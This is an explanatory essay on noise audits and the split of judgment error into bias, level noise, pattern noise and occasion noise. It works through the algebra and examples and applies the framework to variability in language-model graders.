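# Bias, level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise: splitting judgment error in people and language models

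## What a noise audit measures, and what varies when a language model answers

In the study of judgment, noise is unwanted variability in judgments of the same case. For example, two doctors may diagnose the same patient differently, or one doctor may decide differently in the morning and in the afternoon. The vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which divides error into noise and bias (the average error of a set of judgments). To measure noise, an organisation runs a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases separately and someone calculates how much their judgments differ.

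Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make judgments too, such as scoring essays, comparing answers and ranking other models. Their judgments of the same case can change between attempts or when the instructions are reworded. The categories used to describe such variation were developed for people, and whether they fit models depends on what an audit measures and what changes when a model answers.

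### Judgments, and why some differences are unwanted

In this literature, a judgment is a measurement whose instrument is a mind. It combines scattered information about one item into a single score or verdict. The judge is whoever makes the judgment, such as a magistrate, an underwriter or a radiologist. In a human audit, every judge is a person. The case is the item being judged, such as a defendant, an insurance risk or an essay. The true value is the answer an error-free judgment would give, such as the loss a policy will cause.

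Often nobody learns the true value. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* points out that doctors can't check many of their predictions, because nobody sees how a patient would have fared on the other treatment. Other judgments are evaluative, such as how many years in prison a robbery deserves, and nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

Judgment lies between computation, where any disagreement means that someone made a mistake, and taste, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Improving human decision-making by reducing bias and noise*, quotes the book's criterion for judgment, "the expectation of bounded disagreement". Competent people will differ a little, but a large difference suggests that something is wrong.

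The definition of noise covers only unwanted variation. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gave the example of two doctors: if their diagnoses differ, at least one of them is wrong. Organisations have another reason to avoid such variation. Kahneman told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that an insurer regards its underwriters as interchangeable and assigns them to cases more or less at random. A customer's premium therefore depends partly on which underwriter happens to get the case.

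Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that noise is a problem where an organisation wants to speak with one voice, but that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Readers choose their critics and can consult several. Variation also helps when selection follows, as in evolution. Without selection, Kahneman argued in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), noise only does harm.

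Scattered errors do not simply cancel out. The economist Steve Levitt, a former business partner of Kahneman's, questioned this in a 2021 interview, suggesting that a defendant who will get five years on average, sometimes three and sometimes seven, might not mind the scatter much. Kahneman replied with an imaginary court in which a judge sets the sentence and a lottery then adds or subtracts a year or two. He thought few people would tolerate it, because they want like cases to be treated alike. That is an argument from fairness, and Levitt still said that he personally wouldn't care much. An insurer has a simpler reason to care about scatter. A quote that is too low loses money on the policy and one that is too high loses the customer, so the two errors don't offset each other.

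### How an audit runs

A noise audit starts with realistic case files like those the staff handle at work, and everyone in the same role gets the same files. It helps if the organisation writes the files itself. Kahneman told Levitt that people at the insurance company he audited accepted the results because the company's own people had created the materials.

Each judge then works alone and commits to a number, such as a premium or a payout. Organisations tend to dislike this step. Kahneman told Levitt about a university where one reader graded an applicant's essay, wrote the grade on the front page and passed it to a colleague. A visiting psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back. The staff said they had stopped doing that because the readers disagreed so much. An auditor who measured the spread of the front-page grades would have been measuring, in part, how readily the second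 reader followed the first.

Before the results come in, the auditors ask executives how much they expect two randomly chosen judges to differ in their judgments. The auditors record this forecast to show how much disagreement the organisation considers normal, and so that nobody can claim afterwards to have expected the result. They don't use it to measure noise.

The last step is the calculation, which doesn't require a true value. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare it to looking at a shooting target from behind. Viewers can't see the bull's-eye, so they can't tell which team aimed well, but they can see the scatter of the holes as clearly as from the front. Without a true value, the audit can't detect an error that every underwriter shares, such as undercharging for one risk by the same amount, because their quotes still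 agree.

### The insurance audit

The best-known audit took place in 2015 at a large insurer, with 48 underwriters, according to the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership. The cases were routine for these specialists but expensive; in the 2018 interview Kahneman gave the example of insuring financial firms against fraud. He asked the executives to imagine two underwriters picked at random, who quote premiums *a* and *b* for the same risk. The measure of their disagreement is the gap between the two quotes divided by their average:

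$$d = \frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

If one underwriter quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700, the gap is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so *d* is 55%. Forty-eight underwriters form 1,128 such pairs on a single case. The headline figure is the median *d*, which half of the pairs exceed.

The executives expected about 10%. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reported a median of 55% among underwriters and 43% among claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in a variety of industries how much variation they would expect in expert judgments, the median answer was again 10%.

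The measure is easy to misreport. The forecast was of the gap between two people picked at random, but Insurance Thought Leadership describes it as the gap between the high and low prices, which among 48 people would normally be much wider. By the formula, the quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 are exactly the typical pair, and half of all pairs were at least that far apart, but Insurance Thought Leadership presents them as especially extreme.

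The error equation uses the standard deviation of the judgments, not the median gap of 55%. If premiums follow a bell curve, the median gap between two randomly chosen underwriters is about 0.95 standard deviations, so a median gap of 55% implies a standard deviation of roughly 60% of the average premium.

Kahneman's own figures also changed. In 2018 he gave 50% for underwriters and about 58% for claims adjusters, and in 2021 he told Levitt "roughly 50 percent". All of these are far above 10%, so the main finding holds. The cost is less certain. In the book, one senior executive estimates the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Kahneman told Levitt it was probably more than a billion. This was a consulting exercise at one company, so it doesn't show how noisy insurers are in general. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly about a similar result at an investment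 firm, where analysts who valued the same company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average.

### Where the framework came from

Kahneman had spent his career on bias and, by his own account, began working on noise only in his eighties, through consulting. He and Levitt were partners in a small firm, The Greatest Good, and the insurer was one of its clients. The first prominent publication was a 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*, "Noise: How to Overcome the High, Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Decision Making", which Kahneman wrote with three colleagues. As the blogger Jason Collins summarised it, the article argues for examining noise and explains how to deal with it. The book with Sibony and Sunstein followed in May 2021. Kahneman called it premature because the idea deserved fifteen or twenty years of work and he did not have that long.

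Noise in judgment was already known before the book. Marvin Frankel, an American judge, campaigned against arbitrary differences in sentencing in the 1970s, and medical researchers had long measured how well doctors agreed with each other and with their own earlier judgments, which they called rater reliability. The book added a common vocabulary for such findings and a way to measure noise and bias in the same units of error.

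It also treated machines as a cure for noise. On a University of Chicago podcast in 2021, Sunstein said that algorithms are free of noise because "they spit out the same answer every time". *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) still listed consistency among the reasons algorithms outperform people. Fixed formulas are consistent in this way. The Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies, always returns the same total for the same entries. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

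### What can change when a language model judges

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a chunk of text about the size of a word). It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. When it judges a case, its verdict is part of the text it produces this way.

The model itself can change. Companies sell several models at once and replace them often, and each has its own learned parameters and so its own probabilities. *RAudit* (2026) graded five models' answers to the same 1,000 causal reasoning problems twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-4o and once with the newer GPT-5.2. Changing the grader alone moved three of the five models into a different category of behaviour.

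The prompt can change. It is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the case, and any format requirements. "Rate this essay from 1 to 10" and "Give this essay a mark out of ten" set the same task, but they are different inputs and can lead to different probabilities. Prompt sensitivity means differences in output when the wording or format changes but the task does not. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, describes a user's experience of small differences in wording or settings producing substantially different answers.

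The draw of words can change even when model and prompt stay fixed. Most systems do not always take the most probable token; they pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how even the odds are. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

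Suppose a model grading an essay can write only "7" or "8", and "7" has a raw score one point higher. The model writes "7" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero, the system is meant to pick the token with the highest score every time.

In practice, even that setting does not guarantee identical answers. In September 2025, according to the newsletter The Signal, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab switched off the randomness in Qwen3, a large model from Alibaba. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This variation between a model's outputs on exactly the same input is called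 run-to-run variance.

All of this matters most when a model works as a grader. Developers who want to know which of two chatbots writes better summaries can't hire people to read every pair, so they send the texts to another model with some criteria and ask for a score or a choice. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses the second format: the grader answers 0 for the first text, 1 for the second or 2 for neither. The researchers disturbed the surface of the input, for instance with social-media filler words, and counted how often the choice flipped. They had the models they ran locally take the top token every time, so that sampling could not explain the flips. One kind of disturbance flipped about 12% of the choices of a Llama model from Meta, while single kinds flipped only about 2% for a GPT model. (The "noise" in that title is the disturbance in the text, a different thing from disagreement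 between judges.)

Human grades, which are used to check such graders, are also noisy. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied Kahneman's method to the people who label test questions for AI systems, and found enough disagreement to change ChatGPT's estimated performance. Models may be more consistent than people in some fields. On the legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagreed with one another much more than models did, across different model families, settings and prompts.

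Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses one equation to describe hiring panels, grant committees and juries of language models. In it, every evaluator has a lasting bias and a noise term that is new at each judgment. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term occasion noise for variability when the same judge meets the same case again. For example, a radiologist who reads one mammogram on two different days may reach different verdicts. Sending a model the identical prompt twice looks like the same experiment. Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains after differences in the judges' averages are removed. For example, an underwriter may be no stricter than colleagues on average but unusually wary of one kind of client. A new prompt wording that raises some grades and lowers others looks much like pattern noise.

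It is unclear whether a language model's run-to-run variance counts as occasion noise, and whether its prompt sensitivity counts as pattern noise. The likeness may be superficial, since an engineer can reduce the variance between runs by turning the temperature down, while a hospital has no such control over its radiologists. A reworded prompt might amount to a second judge, the same judge on another day, or a slightly different question. The choice of label matters in practice because averaging repeated judgments removes only the variation that repetition brings out. Teams that check whether models recommend a brand commonly ask each question about five times and average the results. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines this practice by splitting the variation according to its sources.

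## How squared error splits into bias and noise

Averaging repeated judgments reduces some errors but does not change others. To work out which, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein measure total error by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the judgments and the true value. Hai-Jew notes that the measure goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who used it in the late 1700s to find the best estimate from measurements that disagree. The judges in the first examples below are people, but the algebra is the same for language models.

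### One case, several judges

Suppose *n* judges assess one case whose true value is *t*. Judge *i* gives the judgment $x_i$, so that judge's error is $e_i = x_i - t$. The bias *b* is the average of these errors:

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$$

Each error equals the bias plus a remainder $u_i$, which the book calls the noisy error:

$$e_i = b + u_i$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$e_i^2 = b^2 + 2b\,u_i + u_i^2$$

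Now average over the judges. The bias is the same number for all of them, so it comes out of the sums:

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + 2b\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^2$$

The cross term, $2b$ times the average noisy error, is always zero. A noisy error is an error minus the bias, so the average noisy error is the average error minus the bias, or $b - b$. That leaves

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

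where noise² is the average squared noisy error, in other words the variance of the judgments. Noise itself is their standard deviation. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't require the judges to work independently.

Take a case with a true value of 10 and four judgments: 12, 14, 16 and 18. The average error is 5.

| Judgment | Error | Squared error | Noisy error | Bias² | Cross term | Squared noisy error |
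| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | −3 | 25 | −30 | 9 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | −1 | 25 | −10 | 1 |
| 16 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 64 | 3 | 25 | 30 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

The cross term can be large for a single judge. It makes the first judge's squared error 4 and the last judge's 64. It cancels over all four judges, so the MSE of 30 is the squared bias of 25 plus the squared noise of 5. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation was "completely trivial" but extremely important once you think about it.

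### What a reduction in noise is worth

If all four judges answered 15, the squared noise would fall by 5 and the MSE would be 25. If each judge instead lowered their answer by about half a point, the squared bias would fall by 5 and the MSE would also be 25. Bias and noise matter equally in the sense that reducing the square of either by the same amount reduces the MSE by the same amount.

The MSE adds the squares of bias and noise, so equal amounts of each add equal error. Sibony made this point on the podcast Social Science Bites (2021), saying that noise causes exactly as much error as bias "for the same quantity of noise or bias". But the quantities are seldom the same, and a one-point cut lowers the MSE more when it comes off the larger of the two. In the example, the bias is 5 and the noise about 2.2. Cutting the bias by one point lowers the MSE by 9, while cutting the noise by one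 point lowers it by only about 3.5.

The calculation also assumes that removing the noise leaves the average unchanged. Suppose management issues a guideline that makes everyone answer 16. The noise is gone, but the bias has risen from 5 to 6 and the MSE from 30 to 36. According to Hai-Jew, the book warns that some ways of reducing noise can produce systematic bias.

Whether bias or noise is larger in practice has to be measured. Kahneman told Nesterak he suspected that noise was often the more serious problem. The Good Judgment Project, which tested ways of improving people's forecasts, provides some support. According to a rule of thumb from researchers who analysed the project, quoted by the blog Commoncog, about 50% of the gain in accuracy came from less noise, 25% from less bias and 25% from more information. Their model has a separate term for information, so these percentages are not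 the shares of bias and noise in the two-part equation above. They also describe improvements in forecasting, which may not resemble underwriting or grading.

### Why noise needs no true value

The true value drops out of the noise term. Write $\bar{x}$ for the average judgment. Then

$$x_i - \bar{x} = (x_i - t) - (\bar{x} - t) = e_i - b = u_i$$

so an auditor who knows only the judgments can calculate every noisy error. If the true value in the example were 15, the bias would be zero and the MSE 5. If it were 100, the bias would be −85 and the MSE 7,230. The squared noise is 5 either way.

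MSE therefore can't be lower than noise², so the MSE of these four judgments is at least 5 whatever the true value is. We can tell that widely scattered judgments are inaccurate as a group without knowing the true value. A tight cluster doesn't show that judgments are accurate, because noise can be close to zero while bias is very large.

If the four judges are a small sample from a large staff, their average depends partly on which judges were picked, and some of what looks like bias is noise that didn't average out. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the summed squares by 3 instead of 4, which raises the estimate of the staff's squared noise to about 6.7 and lowers the estimate of squared bias to about 23.3. The total is still 30.

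### Many cases, and the error that judges share

An organisation judges many cases, and its average error on one of them may be quite different from its average error on another. Let $b_c$ be the judges' average error on case *c*, and let *B* be the average of $b_c$ over all *C* cases. *B* is the overall bias. If every case has the same number of judges, applying the one-case equation to each case and averaging gives

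$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c b_c^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise² is now the average of the variances within cases. The sum on the left is itself an average of squares, so it splits by exactly the same algebra as before:

$$\text{MSE} = B^2 + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c (b_c - B)^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

The middle term is the variance of shared case error, the error that all the judges have in common on a particular case beyond their overall bias.

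Suppose the example has a second case with a true value of 20, and the four judges again answer 12, 14, 16 and 18. Their answers are on average 5 too low for this case and 5 too high for the first. The overall bias is zero and the squared noise is 5, so squared bias plus squared noise is 5, but the actual MSE is 30. The missing 25 is the variance of shared case error, which arises because the judges gave the same answers to two cases whose true values differ by 10.

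Short statements of the equation leave out shared case error. In Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), Kahneman said that the overall error in a set of measurements is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. In The Decision Lab's *Beyond Bias with Olivier Sibony*, Sibony described noise as what is left "after you've removed the shared error, the average error, which is the bias". The shared error and the average error are the same number when there is only one case, but shared error usually varies across cases, so removing the average leaves shared case error behind along with the noise.

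The short form can be made to hold in two ways, but each has a drawback. One is to let "bias²" mean the average of the squared biases on the separate cases. The bias in the two-case example is then 5, although the average error is zero. The other is to count everything except the overall bias as noise. An audit without true values then can't measure noise, because it can't detect shared errors. It seems better to keep separate terms for overall bias, shared case error and noise. Hai-Jew's list of the book's components of error includes bias and the parts of noise (level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise), but not shared case error.

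Shared case error can occur even when nobody has made a mistake. Two houses may have identical files, and every underwriter may quote the same premium for both, but then one house burns down. Measured against the losses, every quote was too low for the house that burned and too high for the other. The book calls what nobody could have known "objective ignorance", and there is a lot of it. In a review of personnel selection that the book cites, judgments of candidates correlated only 0.28 with later performance. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen candidates turns out to be the better performer about 59% of the time.

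The performance of simple formulas also suggests that the middle term is large. Formulas have no noise, yet according to the book, as quoted by Hai-Jew, they are "consistently better than people, but not much better". If noise made up most of human error, removing it should help more than that, unless the formulas added large errors of their own.

Averaging across judges doesn't reduce this term either. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, recalls a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where averaging the entries cancelled individual errors and came close to the truth. He adds that a crowd's average keeps any bias its members share. In the two-case example, averaging the four judges gives 15 on both cases, and the MSE is 25 even though there is no noise and no overall bias. To detect the problem, someone has to learn the true values of several cases and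 check the error in each.

### Where the argument depends on squaring

The equation applies to squared error, and other measures of error behave differently. In the earlier single case, where the true value is 10, the absolute errors are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5. If all four judges answered 15, the average would still be 5. Removing the noise doesn't lower this average because every judge was already too high. It does lower the average squared error, because squaring makes the error of 8 count for much more than the error of 2.

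With yes/no answers, removing noise can do harm. Suppose a language model with one fixed prompt answers a particular question correctly on 40% of its tries. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the true value is 1. The average output is 0.4, so the bias is −0.6 and the squared bias is 0.36. The variance of a yes/no output is the product of the two answers' probabilities, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The MSE is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, which is the share of tries the model gets wrong.

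Averaging a large number of tries removes the noise and lowers the MSE to 0.36. But the average is 0.4, which isn't an answer to a yes/no question. Someone who needs a verdict will normally take a majority vote, which is right less often than a single try. A single try is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 independent tries about 25%, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

The equation still holds for the voted answers. With 101 tries per vote, the squared noise drops from 0.24 to about 0.02, and the squared bias rises from 0.36 to about 0.96. Unlike averaging, a majority vote pushes the result towards whichever answer was already more common. For a question the model gets right on 60% of tries, the same vote raises accuracy to about 98%. So voting raises accuracy on questions the model gets right more often than not, and lowers it where a wrong answer is more common.

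Averaging is appropriate if the user wants a probability. Forecasters are often scored with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability, and by that measure moving from 0.6 to 0.36 is a real improvement. The forecast is still poor, because someone who knew nothing and said 50% would do better, with a score of 0.25.

### Judgments without a single right answer

The other condition is that a true value exists, even if nobody knows it. The book excludes evaluative judgments, such as prison sentences, from the error equation because without a true value it is hard to say what an error would be.

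Their scatter can still be measured. Kahneman told Clearer Thinking about a study in which 208 American federal judges each set sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by about four years. If the sentences for a case follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of roughly three and a half years. Researchers can also find out which judges are harsher and which crimes they disagree about most. But they can't calculate the bias, the MSE, or the share of error that comes from noise. The floor no longer applies either, because it relied on there being one true value, even if unknown.

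The case against noise in sentencing therefore depends on the disagreement between judges being "unwanted", and some researchers who study such disagreement don't describe it that way. Psychologists in the tradition of Egon Brunswik describe each person's judgments by the weights that person gives to different pieces of information, and they call the set of weights a policy. In an email to three reviewers from that tradition, Kahneman (2022) agreed that what his book calls pattern noise is part of what they call policy. He defended the book's term on the grounds that the book is about organisations that want their staff to reach the same judgments. The variance is the same under either name, so whether to call it noise depends on what the organisation is entitled to expect of its staff.

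The same difficulty arises in checking language models that grade text. Developers usually collect several human ratings per item, combine them into one "gold label", and count how often the model agrees with it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that for many items the criteria allow more than one valid reading, so a careful rater may find several ratings reasonable. They call this rating indeterminacy. For example, an online comment may be toxic in one cultural context and harmless in another.

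Most rating tasks make people choose one option anyway. An earlier draft of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models what this does to the data. Each rater begins with a response set, meaning all the options that rater would consistently accept after careful thought. Lapses of attention may alter the set, and then the rater picks one option from it. If $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters who hold each possible response set, the shares choosing each option are

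$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

where the matrix *E* holds the chances of a lapse and the matrix *F* holds the chances of picking each option from a given set.

Suppose raters must label a comment toxic, yes or no, and nobody has a lapse, so *E* changes nothing. The possible response sets are {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}, and raters who accept both answers pick one by tossing a coin:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

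In one group, every rater accepts both answers, so $\theta^* = (0, 0, 1)$. In another, half the raters accept only yes and half accept only no, so $\theta^* = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. Both groups produce 50% yes and 50% no, so a noise audit would report a squared noise of 0.25 for each, the highest possible for a yes/no question. The audit would not show that raters in the first group agree completely about the comment while the second group is evenly divided.

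The remedy is to ask raters for every answer they find reasonable and record the share who accept each one. That share is 1 for both options in the group in agreement, and 0.5 for both in the divided group. Squared error is then usable again, because the model can be compared with a definite target. A model that accepts both answers has no error against the group in agreement and a squared error of 0.25 on each option against the divided group.

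The change affects which model a developer would choose. In the draft, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate comments for toxicity. The usual methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. According to daily.dev's *Validating LLM-as-a-judge systems under rating indeterminacy*, the published version extends the comparison to nine models and eleven rating tasks, and forced choices again lead to poor selections.

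Their model simplifies human raters by assuming that they are all equally prone to lapses and all choose between acceptable options in the same way. Real raters may differ on both counts (some may say yes whenever they are in doubt), and noise audits are meant partly to detect such habits. The new target also comes from the raters, so a mistake that all of them share becomes part of it.

### The bias and variance of machine learning

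Machine learning has an equation that looks almost identical and answers another question. A learning algorithm turns a set of training data *D* into a predictor $\hat{f}_D$. A different sample of data would have produced a different predictor. Suppose the outcome to predict, for an input *x*, is $f(x)$ plus random scatter with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaged over possible training sets and outcomes, the squared error is

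$$\left(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat{f}_D(x)] - f(x)\right)^2 + \text{Var}_D\!\left(\hat{f}_D(x)\right) + \sigma^2$$

The squared term is again a bias, here that of the average predictor. The variance is over training sets and measures how much the prediction for this input would change if one collected new data and trained again. Textbooks often call $\sigma^2$ the noise, which adds to the confusion because $\sigma^2$ describes scatter in the outcomes, not disagreement among judges.

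A noise audit measures the variance among judgments that existing judges make of the same case, whereas variance in the machine-learning sense is measured across models trained on different samples. The two can differ completely. Suppose four predictors, each trained on a different sample of past claims, give 12, 14, 16 and 18 for a claim whose true value is 10. Their variance in the machine-learning sense is 5. If the company installs the predictor that answers 18, it will give that answer every time, with an error of 8 and no noise. Similarly, running an installed language model again on the same prompt shows how its outputs vary from run to run, but not how a model trained on other data would have answered.

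The error equation for judgments doesn't include the trade-off taught in machine-learning courses, where more flexible models tend to have less bias and more variance. An organisation may be able to reduce bias and noise at once. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that measures against noise would almost certainly reduce bias too, because a disciplined procedure stops people from jumping to conclusions.

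### When biases differ from person to person

One objection is that noise may be bias under another name. If one underwriter is too optimistic and another too cautious, each is biased in the ordinary psychological sense, but their differences will show up as noise in an audit that compares them. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that he came to the subject while helping companies combat bias. He said he kept finding its effects unpredictable, and when Kahneman began talking about noise, he realised they were discussing the same thing.

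Kahneman accepted the point and separated two meanings of "bias". He told Nesterak that it can mean an average error or a psychological mechanism that inclines a person towards a certain error. Only the average error appears in the equation. A psychological mechanism raises the average error when it pushes everyone in the same direction, and it adds to the scatter when it pushes people in different directions or by different amounts. He told Clearer Thinking that differences between people's biases are an important source of noise, though not the only one. In Sibony's example of a kitchen renovation, everyone underestimates how long the work will take, which is bias, and some underestimate it more than others, which is noise.

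This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that measuring noise doesn't identify its cause. In the book's words, "Causally, noise is nowhere; statistically, it is everywhere." Sibony argues that, in practice, an organisation often doesn't need to know the cause. It can correct for errors that all point the same way, and reduce errors that point in many directions by averaging people's independent judgments, without finding out what is wrong with each judgment.

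Whether an error counts as bias or noise also depends on whose judgments go into the calculation. Suppose one underwriter is always 5 too high and another is always 5 too low. Each has a squared bias of 25 and no noise when measured alone, but when their judgments are pooled, the bias is zero and the squared noise is 25. The MSE is 25 either way, because the errors are the same.

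## Level, stable pattern and occasion noise: definitions and estimation

If one underwriter is always 5 too high and another always 5 too low, the gap between them is the same on every case and every day. Most colleagues disagree less tidily. An underwriter may quote more than a colleague for restaurants and less for warehouses, and may quote a different premium for the same restaurant next month. Kahneman and colleagues use two further equations to separate these kinds of disagreement. One splits system noise, meaning all the noise among the interchangeable judges of one organisation:

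$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Level noise is variability in the judges' average judgments: some judges are harsher, or quote higher, across all cases. Pattern noise is the rest, and it splits in turn:

$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how particular judges respond to particular cases, and occasion noise comes from changes in one judge's answers to the same case.

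Occasion noise is part of pattern noise, so adding level, pattern and occasion noise together would count occasion noise twice. The review in strategy+business nevertheless lists the three as separate types. It also gives underwriters' differing quotes for one policy as an example of pattern noise, but a single policy can't show pattern noise, because an underwriter who quotes high on that policy may quote high on everything.

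### The model behind the equations

Let $X_{ijk}$ be the judgment that judge *i* gives case *j* on occasion *k*. The judges here are people, and each of them judges every case equally often. The model treats each judgment as a sum of five parts:

$$X_{ijk} = \mu + c_j + l_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of all the judgments. The case effect $c_j$ is the average for case *j* minus the grand mean, and the judge effect $l_i$ is judge *i*'s average minus the grand mean. The judge-by-case interaction $p_{ij}$ is the part of judge *i*'s usual answer to case *j* that the separate judge and case effects do not predict, as when a judge of average severity is harsh on one defendant. The occasion residual $e_{ijk}$ is the judge's answer on one occasion minus the judge's usual answer to that case.

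The variance of the case effects doesn't count as noise. A violent robbery deserves a longer sentence than a petty fraud, and a court that gave every offender seven years would have no case variance at all. In some fields the case variance is a small part of the total. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance. (Case averages may also contain shared case error.)

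The other three variances make up the noise. Subtracting the case's average from a judgment leaves

$$X_{ijk} - (\mu + c_j) = l_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because each judge's interactions add up to zero over the cases, and the residuals add up to zero within each pairing of judge and case. Therefore

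$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{Var}(l) + \text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(e)$$

and these are the squares of level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

### A table worked in full

Suppose two judges each assess two cases twice.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 4 and 6 (average 5) | 8 and 10 (average 9) | 7 |
| Judge B | 9 and 11 (average 10) | 7 and 9 (average 8) | 9 |
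| Case average | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8 |

The judges' averages lie 1 below and 1 above the grand mean of 8, so level noise² is 1. The case averages lie 0.5 below and 0.5 above that mean, so the case variance is 0.25.

To find the interactions, predict each judge's answer from the averages alone. Judge A is 1 lower than average and case 1 is 0.5 lower, so the prediction for A on case 1 is 8 − 1 − 0.5 = 6.5. A's actual average there is 5, which is 1.5 less. The same calculation for the other pairings gives

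| Interaction | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Judge B | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The errors in each row and column add up to zero, but they "do not cancel out in their contribution to noise" (the book, quoted by Hai-Jew) because the calculation squares them. The average squared error is 2.25, which is stable pattern noise².

Each judgment differs by 1 from that judge's average for the case, so occasion noise² is 1. Pattern noise² (stable pattern plus occasion) is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, and system noise² (level plus pattern) is 1 + 3.25 = 4.25.

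Averaging the variance of the judgments within each case gives the same total. The variance is 7.25 for case 1 (judgments of 4, 6, 9 and 11) and 1.25 for case 2 (8, 10, 7 and 9), and the average is 4.25. The judges disagree far more about case 1 because the difference in level and the interaction both put B above A. On case 2, the interaction works in the opposite direction and outweighs the difference in level, so A's average is 1 higher than B's.

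### From the table to a whole staff

These variances describe only these eight judgments. An organisation usually wants to know about its whole staff and its usual run of cases, and small samples distort the figures. The calculation understates occasion noise because it compares a judge's two answers to a case with their own average, which is closer to them than the judge's long-run average would be. It also overstates level noise, since a judge's average over two cases depends partly on which two cases were drawn, and some pattern noise is therefore counted as level noise.

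Analysis of variance corrects for both problems. For each source of variation, the analyst adds up the squared deviations over all the judgments and divides by the number of independent comparisons the data allow, called the degrees of freedom. The results are mean squares. Here they are 8 for judges, 18 for the interaction and 2 for the residual. With *J* cases and *K* occasions, the estimates for a large staff are

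$$\text{occasion}^2 = MS_e, \qquad \text{stable pattern}^2 = \frac{MS_p - MS_e}{K}, \qquad \text{level}^2 = \frac{MS_l - MS_p}{JK}$$

For this table they come to 2, 8 and −2.5. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. The estimate is negative here because the judges react so differently to the two cases that a gap of 2 between their averages could easily be an accident of which cases they saw. With dozens of judges and cases, the corrected and descriptive figures for level noise are close. The corrections for occasion noise and stable pattern noise depend on the number of repeats, so they are still needed with more judges and cases. With two answers per case, the descriptive method counts half of occasion noise² as stable pattern noise². This table has only two judges and two cases, so it can illustrate the definitions but can't support an estimate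 for anyone else.

### Why one judgment per case is not enough

Most noise audits ask each person about each case once. If the audit had stopped after the first answers, 4 and 8 from judge A and 9 and 7 from judge B, level noise² would still be 1 and the remaining variance 2.25, but we couldn't tell how much of that 2.25 was stable pattern noise and how much was occasion noise. If both judges gave exactly the same answers a month later, all of it would be stable pattern noise. If A instead answered 7 and 5, and B answered 6 and 10, each judge's departures on the two cases would reverse, the interactions would average to zero over the two rounds, and the whole 2.25 would be occasion noise. A single round gives only the sum $p_{ij} + e_{ij1}$ for each judge and case, which can be split in infinitely many ways.

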